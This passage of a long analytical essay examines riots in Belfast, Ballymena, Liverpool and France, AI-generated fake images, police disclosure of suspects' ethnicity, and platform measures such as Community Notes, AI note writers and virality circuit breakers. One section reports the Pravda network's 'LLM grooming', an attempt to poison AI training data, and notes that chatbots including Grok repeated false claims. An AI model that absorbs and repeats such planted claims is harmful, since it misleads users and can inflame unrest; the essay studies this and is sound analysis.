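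AI contributed little to the riots. Nobody could have mistaken the boat picture for news. The Journal also found AI-made images advertising the road closures, which were more closely connected with the riots because they publicised the plan. But the plan had already circulated as text, and someone could have typed it onto a plain background in a few minutes.

### Paramilitaries, and the precedent of Ballymena

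Many people in Belfast expected the riots. A Sudanese refugee who helped families out of their homes told the BBC, "We knew this would be coming" (Melley, 2026, *What to know about the stabbing that set off fiery riots*). It was the third summer in a row with riots against migrants in Northern Ireland. According to Just Security's *Northern Ireland’s Racist Violence Has a Familiar Playbook* (2026), police recorded 1,507 racially motivated crimes in the year to March 2026, the most since records began in 2004, and human rights groups warned in the weeks before the riots that widespread violence was close.

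Belfast also has a history of sectarian violence that Southport lacks. During the Troubles, a conflict from the late 1960s to 1998 over whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom, armed groups on both sides intimidated their opponents, including by burning families out of their homes. Some of the loyalist groups, which fought to keep Northern Ireland British, still exist. Arab News' *Belfast riots show lingering scars of decades of sectarian unrest* (2026) reports that the riots mostly took place in loyalist districts, many of them "interface areas" where fences still separate Protestants from Catholics.

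The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's reporter, who grew up in a Belfast family that had been bombed out of its home during the conflict, wrote that the riots would not have happened without at least the tacit support of loyalist paramilitaries. Just Security reports that well-known paramilitary figures stood watching while young men went from door to door. Their presence shows that they tolerated the violence but does not establish that they ordered it, and the chief constable said it was too early to tell whether paramilitaries were directing events. If the riots did depend on paramilitary consent, that is a local condition that no change to a social media platform would remove.

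Ballymena, a town north-west of Belfast, had a similar riot in June 2025. Police had charged two 14-year-old Roma boys with attempting to rape a teenage girl. A vigil for her was peaceful until masked people broke away and attacked homes. The violence lasted more than a week, spread to other towns, injured more than 100 police officers and drove out dozens of Roma and Bulgarian families. Prosecutors later dropped the charges before any trial. The accusation the rioters acted on had come from the police and a court rather than a stranger on X, and no fact-checker could have refuted it that week.

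Neither riot depended on a false name or an invented asylum claim. In both places, people responded to an accusation against one or two individuals by attacking uninvolved neighbours. This response is unjustified whether or not the accusation is true, and a correction about the suspect does not address it.

### Liverpool: the police speak within two hours

At about 6 p.m. on 26 May 2025, a car drove into supporters at Liverpool FC's victory parade, injuring dozens of people. At 7.53 p.m., Merseyside Police, the force that had said little about the Southport suspect, emailed a statement describing the arrested man as white, British, 53 years old and from the Liverpool area. The BBC's *Why police released details about Liverpool crash suspect so quickly* explains that forces in England and Wales usually give only a suspect's age and where the arrest took place. The extra detail was clearly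 meant to stop people from blaming a migrant or an Islamist terrorist.

Many people blamed one anyway. For *Fuelling Hate* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, searched X for posts about the crash up to 28 May and read the 1,000 with the most views. Of these, 55 made false or misleading claims about the driver and had 29 million views in total. Only two carried a Community Note. One post, which said that the driver was young and not white and that the media had been "caught lying", had 1.6 million views within a day and got its note after five days.

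Some of the rumours made use of the police statement. A video showed a man struggling with officers on the ground, and Euronews (2025) found users who said that he was the 53-year-old and that the real driver was someone else. Others pointed to a clip of a man clowning in a police hat in the back of a police car. Lead Stories' *Image of Bearded Man Does NOT Show Liverpool Car Ramming Suspect* (2025) reports that Merseyside Police confirmed he was not the suspect either. People who distrust the police can accept a true statement about an arrest and still conclude that the police have arrested the wrong man.

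The Center for Countering Digital Hate compared the 29 million views with 24.7 million for "credible" posts and concluded that falsehoods had often spread further. The comparison is uneven because the false posts could come from any account on X, while the credible ones came from only six news organisations and four official accounts. The count therefore omits everyone else who repeated the police description. Some of the 55 posts may also date from the two hours before the statement, when the people posting could not have known the claims were false.

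Marc Owen Jones counted 27 million impressions for similar posts about the Southport attacker. The two counts used different methods, so they are only roughly comparable, but false claims seem to have reached audiences of similar size in both cases. Riots followed only in the Southport case, so a large number of views is a poor predictor of a riot.

The police statement may have made the difference by changing what people believed rather than what they saw. Researchers cited in *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK* found that a swift and coordinated response helped reduce the risk of misinformation spreading out of control, which is a narrower claim than that it prevented a riot. But Liverpool also differed from Southport in other ways. Nobody died in the crash, whereas the Southport attacker killed three young girls. Hundreds of people had gone to prison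 over the previous summer's riots, which may have deterred others. The suspect was also a white local man, and witnesses and neighbours would soon have begun to say so even if the police had kept quiet.

### What the cases can rule out

| Case | Suspect | What the police disclosed before any riot | Riot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southport, 2024 | Born in Cardiff to Rwandan parents | His birthplace, and that a name online was false | Yes |
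| Liverpool, 2025 | White British man | Ethnicity and nationality, within two hours | No |
| Ballymena, 2025 | Two Roma boys | The charges | Yes |
| Belfast, 2026 | Sudanese refugee | Nationality, after 11 hours and at first wrongly | Yes |

Belfast shows that a riot can happen without a false claim that the suspect is a migrant, and Liverpool shows that such a claim can spread widely without causing a riot. One clear example is enough to support each conclusion, so differences between the cities do not weaken them much.

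The Belfast riots do not settle whether people in Southport would have rioted without the false claim, because Belfast had a film of the attack, paramilitaries and experience of rioting from two earlier summers. The Belfast suspect was also a refugee, and it is quite possible that such crowds need to believe that a suspect is one, whether or not it is true. If so, the rumour mattered a great deal in Southport, where the facts did not support that belief, and the Belfast riots are no evidence to the contrary.

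The most useful comparison would be a case as terrible as the Southport murders in which the police immediately said that the suspect was white and British. The 2025 Liverpool case comes closest, but the crime was much less terrible.

### When should the police disclose ethnicity?

On 13 August 2025 the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, and the National Police Chiefs' Council issued interim guidance on disclosing suspects' ethnicity and nationality. According to the College's *Forces encouraged to disclose ethnicity and nationality in specific cases* (2025), forces should confirm either detail in high-profile cases where there is a policing purpose, a risk to public safety, false information that is raising tension, or great public interest. The Home Office decides whether to confirm a suspect's immigration status. So the guidance would not have let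 a force deny on its own authority the half of the Southport rumour that called the suspect an asylum seeker.

Under the permanent guidance, from February 2026, police "may consider" disclosing these details when they arrest someone and "should confirm" them when they charge someone, according to the College of Policing's *Arrests, charges and judicial outcomes*. Disclosure before a charge, which Merseyside Police made within two hours of the Liverpool crash, therefore remains optional. The firmer rule applies too late for many riots. The crowd attacked the Southport mosque before police had charged anyone, and in Belfast, where the guidance does not apply, police announced the charge at 6.45 p.m., when people were already gathering. Diana Johnson, the policing minister at the time of the interim guidance, agreed that false information could still spread if forces waited for a charge, according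 to DESIblitz's *Police Told to Consider Revealing Ethnicity of Suspects*.

Morning Star's *New police guidance to release suspects' ethnicity ‘inhumane’* (2025) reported that anti-racism campaigners had called the interim guidance "inhumane". One objection is that the police normally publish facts because they are relevant, so giving a suspect's ethnicity implies that it helps to explain the crime. Supporters can reply that people will guess anyway, and that a false guess does more harm to minorities than a true statement. That reply is convincing when the suspect is white, but disclosing that a suspect is not white confirms what the people most hostile to minorities were hoping to hear.

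Police forces may then be tempted to disclose a suspect's ethnicity quickly when he is white and stay silent when he is not, and the public would soon learn to interpret the silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 suspects in high-profile cases are white British, and that the police disclose this for 56 of them but disclose the ethnicity of only 6 of the other 30. Of the 38 suspects whose ethnicity is not disclosed, 24, or 63 per cent, are not white British. Someone who hears nothing would be right to raise their estimate that a suspect is not white British from 30 per cent to 63. Two days after the Liverpool crash, Dal Babu, a former senior officer in London, called the release "unprecedented" and said forces might face demands for the same details in future cases (Mohdin, Dodd and Syal, 2025, *Suspect Disclosure of details may create 'difficulties' for police*).

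If police followed a fixed rule on disclosing suspects' ethnicity and nationality, people could infer less from their silence. The Spectator Australia argued that the interim guidance left so much to each force that similar cases would be treated differently, which would invite claims of a cover-up. It wanted police to state both details whenever they publicise a charge, with rare exceptions, and usually on arrest in sensitive cases. Such a rule would be fairer between suspects, but it would attach ethnicity to far more crime reports, which is what the campaigners object to. The College of Policing chose to leave forces discretion. *New guidance to provide consistency in information given by police*, its announcement of the permanent version, states that police will not routinely confirm these details.

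No rule of this kind would have calmed Belfast. The PSNI disclosed the suspect's nationality on the morning after the attack, corrected a mistake within three hours, and said that afternoon that it had no sign of terrorism and was looking for nobody else. Critics had wanted Merseyside Police to do all of this in 2024. But the facts about the suspect matched what the organisers had already assumed. The statement most likely to shame rioters came from Ogilvie's family on Wednesday, after the houses had burned. They said that migrants made a deeply valuable contribution to the country and asked people not to riot in his name.

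## France, October 2026: fake pictures of a real riot

In Belfast, false claims about the victim spread before the riot, even if its organisers did not need them. In France in October 2026, the best-known fake pictures appeared after people had looted shops in several cities and burned a town hall, so the pictures cannot have started the riots. They became part of a dispute over who was to blame, in which President Emmanuel Macron complained about AI-generated images without saying which ones.

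### From school protests to looting

The riots followed weeks of student protests, some of them violent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *France counts cost of violent protests, 1,800 arrested*. The students wanted more money for education, and anger about the cost of living brought in other groups. On Saturday 17 October, students demonstrated across the country alongside climate activists, farmers and former members of the yellow vests, a movement that began in 2018 over fuel taxes. The Interior Ministry counted 550,000 people, while Henshell's *France’s October 17 protests* (2026) puts the total at up to 800,000.

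A minority of protesters caused most of the damage. ABC News' *How France’s worst rioting in years erupted and how the government responded* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands marched peacefully, but others fought the police, burned cars and stormed public buildings, and the authorities said that thousands of businesses had been damaged or looted. Yaktu's *Après les violences du 17 octobre, le gouvernement instaure des couvre-feux ciblés* (2026) lists Paris, Marseille, Lyon, Lille, Nice and Limoges among the cities affected. In Limoges, fire badly damaged the town hall. Clashes and looting continued on Sunday, by which time police had arrested 2,397 people and 997 members of the security forces had been injured, according to Ynet's *‘They wanted to bring down the Republic’* (2026).

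Macron blamed "insurrectionist elements from radical far-left groups, joined by numerous criminals". Sebastian Roché, a researcher who studies policing, told the Associated Press that the far left was too small and loosely organised to account for violence on this scale. French intelligence services put the movement at about 3,000 people. Its activists usually attack banks and McDonald's restaurants, whereas looters choose sportswear and electronics shops because they want the goods. Roché also said that police weapons had maimed six people in three weeks of protests, which may have made some crowds angrier. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, admitted a lack of anticipation and a "loss of control" in some cities.

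None of these explanations depends on a false story. The riots grew out of demonstrations whose date everyone knew in advance, so nobody needed a rumour to know when to turn up. They did not follow a single crime, as in Southport, or the release of a video, as in Southampton.

### The couple on the Place de la République

The most famous fake picture was based on a spoken report. On the evening of 17 October, while looting was still going on, Dominique Rizet, a police and justice consultant for the French news channel BFMTV, said on air that he had just read a message from a police source. According to the message, attackers had robbed a couple aged 80 on the Place de la République in Paris and left them almost naked. By the next day, X users were sharing what looked like a photograph of the couple in their underwear, with masked rioters nearby.

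Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) reports that the fact-checkers ran the picture through two tools on 19 October. The first found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed and several companies' image generators now add. The second, from OpenAI, identified the picture as made with OpenAI's tools. *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (Theodosiou, 2026) reached the same conclusion nine days later.

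Zaki (2026) writes in *Fake et intox record ont cherché à ternir les manifs en France* that BFMTV relayed the picture on 17 October. But Lead Stories examined a 34-second clip of the broadcast and found that it showed police, firefighters and barricades while Rizet talked, but not the couple. The story most likely came first, and somebody then used AI to illustrate it.

The watermark proves that the picture is fake, but the attack could still have happened. Zaki reports that Paris prosecutors had received no complaint and had no evidence of such an attack. This makes the story doubtful, since police officers supposedly knew about the couple and one would expect some record of them. But a frightened couple might not have made a complaint, and the police were busy that night.

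A television channel gave an unconfirmed story some authority, as 7 News had done after the Bondi Junction attack, and an AI-generated picture then seemed to confirm it. An old photograph would hardly have fitted such an unusual story. Zaki says the picture had 10 million views in total. But anyone who believed it would have been angry with the rioters, so it is hard to see how it could have led people to join them.

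### Other fakes, old footage and foreign footage

Much of the other false material did not involve AI. The table draws on Zaki; Lee and Summers's *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*; Bayo Pérez and Hernaiz's *No hay pruebas de que hubiera individuos con fusiles de asalto AK-47* (2026); and the *EU Unrest Report* (2026) by Alliance4Europe, a group that campaigns against disinformation.

| Claim or image | When it circulated | What checkers found |
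|---|---|---|
| Video of migrants hanging Palestinian and Jordanian flags on the Eiffel Tower | After reports of the riots | Meta's detection tool found signs of AI, and the pole at the top does not match the real tower |
| Aerial picture of Paris burning | After the riots | AI made it |
| Men carried AK-47 rifles at the protests | By 22 October | The French domestic security service denied it, and reporters found no images of the rifles |
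| Immigrants set fire to Limoges town hall | After the fire | No evidence supports it |
| Looters emptying a sports shop | After the riots | Real footage from Los Angeles in November 2023 |
| Street sellers offering looted goods | By 21 October | Real footage from Madrid, online since 12 October |
| Protesters in Paris covering their faces | 24 October | Real footage from Tirana, in Albania |
| Police using water cannon in Lyon | 24 October | Also from Tirana |

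As far as the dates are known, all of this came after the violence had begun. Some of it could have influenced the next round of protests, on 24 October. But police made 1,314 arrests that day, by a provisional count, down from 2,628 on 17 October. A week of viral fakes evidently did not lead to a bigger riot, although the authorities were also better prepared and had imposed local curfews.

Television channels broadcast the Albanian footage by mistake. A presenter on the news channel CNews described the people covering their faces as behaving like future rioters. About 15 minutes later the channel apologised, and the presenter said the control room had mixed up its international video feeds. The public broadcaster Franceinfo corrected its error after three minutes. Such errors can happen without AI or any intention to deceive. A correction within minutes on the same channel probably reaches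 many of the people who saw the error, but a fact check of the Eiffel Tower video, which had more than six million views on X, does not reach the video's viewers in this way.

Real footage may have reached more people than the fakes did. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces an X post from the afternoon of 17 October by someone who claimed to have just lived through indescribable scenes in Marseille. The post had 47.8 million views, about three times as many as the couple picture and the Eiffel Tower video combined. If it is genuine, it is more likely than the fakes to have influenced people who were deciding that evening whether to go out, though it is unclear how many of its views came before they decided.

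The AI videos of the January 2026 protests in Iran appeared in very different conditions. The Iranian government had restricted the internet, so people outside the country who wanted news could get few real pictures. Chopra (2026), in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction*, reports that NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, found seven AI-generated videos with about 3.5 million views in total. Opponents of the government shared one of women smashing a militia vehicle, and its supporters shared videos of invented counter-protests. Many of the people using the generators were abroad. The lack of real pictures explains the demand for these videos well, but France had live television and people streaming from the streets. The picture of the couple filled a much smaller gap, since only one event was missing and nobody seemed to have filmed it.

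### Claims of foreign interference

On 21 October, during a visit to Qatar, Macron said there had been "foreign manipulation of information in the aftermath" of the looting, according to ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026). In that remark, he was describing what happened after the looting and did not accuse anyone abroad of starting the unrest. He also criticised foreign leaders, including Donald Trump, who had blamed Muslim migrants for the riots without offering evidence.

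The Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, had gone further the day before. There had also been clashes and looting in Milan, and Pagani (2026), in *Il caos delle piazze e la tentazione della regia*, reported that Crosetto called the violence in Italian cities the product of a hybrid war fought through TikTok, YouTube and other social media. Hybrid war means hostile action by a state that stops short of open fighting, such as sabotage or covert propaganda. Ciriaco and Foschini (2026), in *C’e’ una regia russa dietro gli scontri in piazza di Milano?*, reported that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's office believed "external entities" had inflamed the protests, but that she wanted firm evidence before saying so publicly. Matteo Salvini, another member of the government, dismissed talk of the Russians as strange.

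The Italian suspicions were based partly on online messages that had called more people onto the streets, and on how well whoever sent them had hidden their identity. This is weak evidence of a foreign state, because anyone who calls people to a riot has a reason to hide. The founder of the Telegram group in Southport also used a false name. A researcher at Italy's National Research Council similarly told Leccese (2026), in *Scontri e social, l’esperto del Cnr*, that hatred online does not prove a foreign attack.

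Alliance4Europe offers the most detailed evidence about France. It studied 547,471 posts in nine languages from social media and news sites, and found no evidence that a foreign actor started the protests. The group exists partly to expose foreign interference, so it had good reason to report any such evidence. It did find attempts to exploit the protests. In the six weeks before 17 October, a network of automated accounts posted 639 coordinated messages, which Alliance4Europe attributes with high confidence to a Russian operation known as Doppelganger. The messages used real grievances to attack Ukraine, claiming for example that every euro sent to Kyiv was stolen from "our common prosperity".

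Unlike the fake pictures, these messages came before the violence, so they could have contributed to it. But they had about 7.4 million views in total, an average of fewer than 12,000 each, and they were in four languages, so only some of those views can have come from people in France. They also expressed opinions on issues that people were already angry about, and nobody has shown that any rioter read one.

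The study found that after the riots, about one in 33 posts in French directly blamed migrants or Islam, compared with nearly one in five in English. The claim that immigrants had burned Limoges town hall appeared about six hours earlier in English than in French, and circulated 3.6 times as much. It mostly reached people in other countries, who saw the fire as an argument about their own immigration policies. A rumour that starts in the local language might bring a crowd onto the streets, as in Southport.

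Some of the material may also reach chatbots. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network published 1,018 articles about the unrest on 28 sites, copying them from one site to the next within minutes. Researchers suspect that the network tries to get its claims into AI training data, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". In an earlier test that was not about the French riots, ten AI tools repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. The risk resembles the one with Grok in Southampton, since copies of the same article on 28 sites can look like separate sources.

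On 19 October a European Commission spokesperson urged platforms to deal with the amplification of calls for violence, but the Commission announced no formal proceedings under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to EconoTimes' *EU Defends Peaceful Protest in France, Urges Platforms to Curb Incitement* (2026). On 21 October Euronews' *No evidence foreign powers sparked Europe’s riots, but they exploited them* (2026) reported that Brussels had refused to act because it lacked evidence. The next day il Giornale's *Disinformazione e interferenze dietro le proteste* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the EU was looking at accounts suspected of inflaming the riots. The two reports are compatible, since officials would have to examine the accounts before they had grounds to act.

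On 24 October the French government considered cutting off TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, and two days later it proposed a law that would make platforms remove calls to insurrection within an hour or risk being blocked, according to Lausson (2026), in *Un amendement au Sénat obligerait TikTok, Instagram et X à retirer en*. Because such a law is aimed at calls to riot, it would not obviously cover a fake picture of a robbed couple.

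### Calling pictures fake without saying which

In Qatar, Macron also said that people had seen "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". This was true, but the Associated Press noted that he did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false. He could easily have done both, since Lead Stories had published its check of the couple picture two days earlier.

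The omission matters because of the liar's dividend, the advantage of being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. Popular AI traces the term to a 2019 article by the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. Someone embarrassed by a genuine recording may only need to raise doubt about it, without producing a rival recording or proving anything wrong with the genuine one. The witness then has to defend the recording before anyone discusses what it shows.

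Suppose someone has seen 20 clips of the riots, two of which were made with AI. If an official identifies those two, the other 18 stay as credible as before or become more so. If the official says only that some clips are fake, the viewer has a reason to doubt all 20. People are unlikely to doubt every clip equally, though. A supporter of the protests may decide that clips of looting are fake, while a supporter of the police may decide that a clip of a protester who lost an eye is fake.

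The French government had something to gain from such doubts, because real footage showed both its loss of control and the force its police had used. But there is no sign that Macron dismissed any genuine recording, and Popular AI, which criticises his remarks, concedes that they do not prove he did. A vague warning can make viewers doubt real footage whether or not the speaker intends it. Labels that AI companies attach to their output can support a claim that a particular picture is fake, as the watermark did for the picture of the couple, but nobody can check a claim about images the speaker does not identify.

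Experiments suggest that the liar's dividend is real but limited. *The Liar's Dividend*, by the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real politician's scandal, and some then saw a made-up response in which the politician dismissed the story as false. This response raised support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence when the scandal appeared as text, but it had little effect when participants saw the scandal on video. The false denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

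These results are only partly reassuring about France. Most of the evidence of the riots was video, which was harder to deny in the experiments. But the researchers ran them before convincing AI video became common, and people who have since seen many fakes may find a denial more believable. Also, the politicians in the experiments denied a specific story about themselves, whereas Macron cast doubt on unspecified pictures of other people. An experiment closer to the French case would show participants a mixture of real and fake riot footage, have an official either identify the fakes or say only that some exist, and measure how much of the real footage participants still believe.

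## What platforms can do in the first hours

Fact-checkers identified the fake picture of the robbed French couple two days after the looting. Platforms can act sooner, because their software records a post's spread as it happens. In the invented example, a rumour grows from 100 shares at six in the evening to 38,720 by ten, and about 70 per cent of the shares come in the last hour. A strong enough measure can therefore prevent many of them even if it starts at nine.

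### Community Notes

X's main response to false posts is Community Notes. Volunteers write short corrections, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Under a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could decide what counted as false.

The software infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the formula it uses to predict how a particular volunteer will rate a particular note:

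predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

Actual ratings range from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that runs from negative to positive numbers. If only raters at the positive end like a note, a positive fₙ explains their ratings and iₙ stays low. If raters at both ends like it, no value of fₙ fits both groups' ratings, so iₙ has to be higher. A note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks.

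The formula also works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero. A note with ten real ratings therefore needs them to exceed the software's predictions by an average of 0.76, while one with 50 needs only 0.47. This stops a few friends from getting a note published on their own, but it also delays publication. Laprevotte found that, of some 530,000 notes that met the other main conditions and fell short only on iₙ, about a third would have appeared if they had received more ratings of the same quality.

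Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured what happens to a post after a note becomes visible on it. They followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared each of these with an average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted so that reposts, likes, replies and views had grown in the same way before the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from the difference that emerged over the next 48 hours.

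| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The effect over a post's whole life is smaller because most people had shared or seen the post before the note appeared. The fastest quarter of notes, which appeared within 12 hours, cut total reposts by 24.9 per cent. The slowest quarter, which took at least 47 hours, cut them by 0.1 per cent. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) used a different method on a larger sample and found an average reduction in spread of 62 per cent. They also warned that notes may come too late for the most viral stage.

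Someone can join a crowd outside a mosque without reposting anything, so a note's modest effect on views may matter more for riots than its large effect on reposts. But people who saw a post after the note appeared could at least read the correction.

### How long a note takes

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, a 2025 analysis of notes on X, reports that posts that received a helpful note got it after a median of 15.3 hours. The mean was 65.7 hours because some notes came very late.

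Notes were also slow to appear during the English riots. The think tank Demos found that they took an average of 19 hours on the first day of rioting, according to The New World's *The Southport riots and Twitter's failure*. At that pace, a note on a post from noon on 30 July would have appeared at seven the next morning, after the crowd had attacked the mosque. Only 4.6 per cent of notes in the Demos dataset were visible, according to Full Fact's *One year on, has the Government learned the lessons*. Misleading posts whose notes never appeared had 86 million views, counting only posts that were still online almost a year later.

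A crisis is difficult for a system that requires raters to agree, because they have as few facts as everyone else and may disagree about whether to believe the police. A note on the first post to name Ali Al-Shakati could have pointed out that the post gave no source, but few people outside the police could have shown that afternoon that the name was wrong.

### What AI-written notes have changed

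Writing a Community Note used to take longer than rating it. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that health posts waited a median of 10.4 hours for a first note, and that raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. In September 2025, X began letting AI writers propose notes, though people still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who are on the team that runs Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the daily number of visible notes rose by 86 per cent in the first year. Their own AI writer, which uses versions of Grok, produced 52 per cent of the visible notes in June 2026.

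Raters have not kept up with the growth in proposed notes. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of proposed notes rose by 59 per cent and the number of ratings per note fell by 35 per cent, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0 per cent of AI notes became visible, compared with 8.9 per cent of human notes. But both AI and human notes that got a verdict took about six hours to get it.

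*Fact-check? True!* (2026) looked at posts that users had asked Grok to check. For posts that received a note, the median first note came half an hour after the first question to Grok. For posts where a note became visible, the median wait was 7.3 hours, and only 11.4 per cent of these posts had a visible note within an hour of the question.

AI writers also have to wait for X to send them posts, which it does after users request a note or show doubt in other ways, such as asking Grok whether a post is true. Even in the fastest of X's four feeds, the median post was about three hours old when it arrived, although a tenth arrived within nine minutes. Relying on one company's models is also risky. In Southampton, Grok repeated the names of the wrong officers, and a note based on the same posts could do the same. Human raters would then have to notice the mistake.

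Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added about 36,000 published notes, but the notes that X had also published came out a median of only 0.9 hours earlier. Demos and Full Fact want a bigger change. Malik, in *From Southport to Epping*, describes "Fast Notes", which would let platforms respond to high-risk posts without waiting for consensus, and Full Fact suggests using outside experts. This could save many hours, but people who distrust the authorities may distrust the experts too.

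### Pausing posts that spread too fast

A platform can also slow the spread of a post before anyone knows whether it is true. In 2020 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed "virality circuit breakers". When a post's views and shares rise sharply, the software stops recommending it, which gives moderators time to check it. The post stays online, and the platform can restore its normal reach if the claim proves true. Facebook was reportedly piloting a similar system that year (Engadget, *Facebook is reportedly testing a 'virality circuit breaker' to stop misinformation*).

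In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) simulated this and other measures. They fitted a model, adapted from research on infectious disease, to 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 American election. They then used the model to rerun each burst of sharing with a measure in place.

| Simulated measure | Reduction in total posts |
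|---|---|
| Remove everything on the topic after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove everything on the topic after four hours | 55.6% |
| Lower "virality" by 10 per cent after four hours | 45.3% |
| Make everyone 10 per cent less likely to share, from the start | 26.4% |

In the model, a 10 per cent reduction after four hours can do more than a 10 per cent reduction from the start because the two percentages measure different things. The researchers simulated the circuit breaker by lowering a hidden quantity that represents how infectious a topic is, and the prompt to share less by reducing each user's number of followers. Nobody knows what change to a real feed would lower the hidden quantity by 10 per cent, so the 45.3 per cent figure is not a forecast of what a platform would achieve.

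The figures in the table also apply only if the platform acts on every false story. If it acts on only a fifth of them, the benefit shrinks accordingly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore simulated a modest combination of measures, including circuit breakers on only 5 per cent of content and a prompt that makes everyone share 10 per cent less. Together these cut the total by 53.3 per cent.

Moderators' time limits how many posts a platform can review. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) rejected a version of the circuit breaker in which moderators review every post with 100 likes, comments or shares, because there would be too many. A platform could avoid most of that work by applying a breaker for one evening, only to posts about a particular attack.

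A platform that slows a story before it has been checked may be holding back genuine reporting. In 2020 the FBI warned Facebook about a possible Russian disinformation operation concerning Joe Biden's family. When the New York Post published corruption allegations against the family that autumn, Facebook sent the story to fact-checkers and lowered its ranking while waiting for their verdict. In a letter to a congressional committee, Meta (2024), Facebook's parent company, acknowledged that the reporting was not Russian disinformation and that "we shouldn't have demoted the story". Facebook no longer lowers a story's ranking in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers.

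### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

WhatsApp has no ranked feed to adjust, and encryption prevents the company from reading messages. It limits forwarding instead. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) studied a version of the limit that let a user forward a message to at most five chats at once. The paper combined a model of how epidemics spread with data from WhatsApp in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and found that the limit delayed messages considerably but could not stop highly viral ones from spreading through public groups.

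Someone who forwards a message to five groups of 200 people can reach 1,000 people, any of whom can do the same. In April 2020 WhatsApp tightened its forwarding limit for messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards, allowing users to send them to only one chat at a time. The company later reported that the number of such messages had fallen by 70 per cent, but that figure does not include text that people copied into a new message.

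A delay that makes almost no difference in an election campaign could be valuable after a stabbing. If a rumour takes three hours longer to cross a city, the police may have published the facts by then, and fewer people will have heard it before dark. The limit is also already in force when the rumour starts, so nobody has to decide whether a message is true.

### Changing what the feed shows

Researchers have tested new rankings on X without the company's help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues gave volunteers a browser extension that intercepted a batch of 35 posts, five of them advertisements, each time they loaded the "For You" feed. The extension sent the text to a server, where software picked out the political posts, scored them for hostility towards the other party and for antidemocratic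 attitudes, and moved the highest-scoring ones down or up.

The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign and had 1,256 participants. Showing people less of this material made them about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing them more made them about two points colder. In an earlier experiment, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), people whose feed ranked such posts lower were less hostile, scoring about 69 points compared with 75, and spent as much time on the feed as other participants. A platform might therefore lose little business by ranking these posts lower.

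Neither experiment measured violence or belief in a rumour. Software that detects hostility would probably have caught many of the posts blaming migrants for the Southport attack, but it might well have missed the Channel3 Now article, which gave the false name in the neutral tone of a news report.

Facebook has gone further with emergency settings, which staff called "break glass" measures, around elections and unrest. These let the company temporarily show people less of certain kinds of material, including posts not yet confirmed to break the rules. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) studied about a billion posts that Americans reshared on Facebook around the 2020 election. The spread of misinformation fell sharply when the company was moderating most aggressively, and the spread of political posts in general fell less. The timing suggests that the measures worked, but Facebook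 made several changes at once, and people's interest in the news was changing too.

Search suggestions are easier to fix. After the Southport attack, TikTok's search suggestions and X's trending topics both included the false name. A company can remove a name from such lists within minutes without deleting anyone's posts. The effect on a riot is unknown and may be small, but a suggestion shows the rumour to people who searched only for the town's name. Manzi and Rose (2025), in *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure*, argue that the platforms' slowness may have contributed significantly to the violence.

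### Payments and calls to violence

Many of the accounts in these cases spread false stories for money, so a platform can make the stories less profitable. In October 2023 Elon Musk announced that posts with a Community Note would stop earning a share of X's advertising revenue. Since few posts about Southport received a visible note, the rule can't have cost the people who posted them much. On Facebook and Instagram, by contrast, a note affects neither a post's reach nor its author's income, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions on content.

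Withholding money can discourage people from posting the next rumour, but it does not stop one that is already spreading. An operator who runs several accounts may also not mind losing one. Platforms could hold back all earnings from posts about an attack for a few days, then pay those whose claims proved true. That would remove the reward for being first without anyone having to judge the claims that evening. It would not deter people who want to start a riot, since they aren't doing it for the money.

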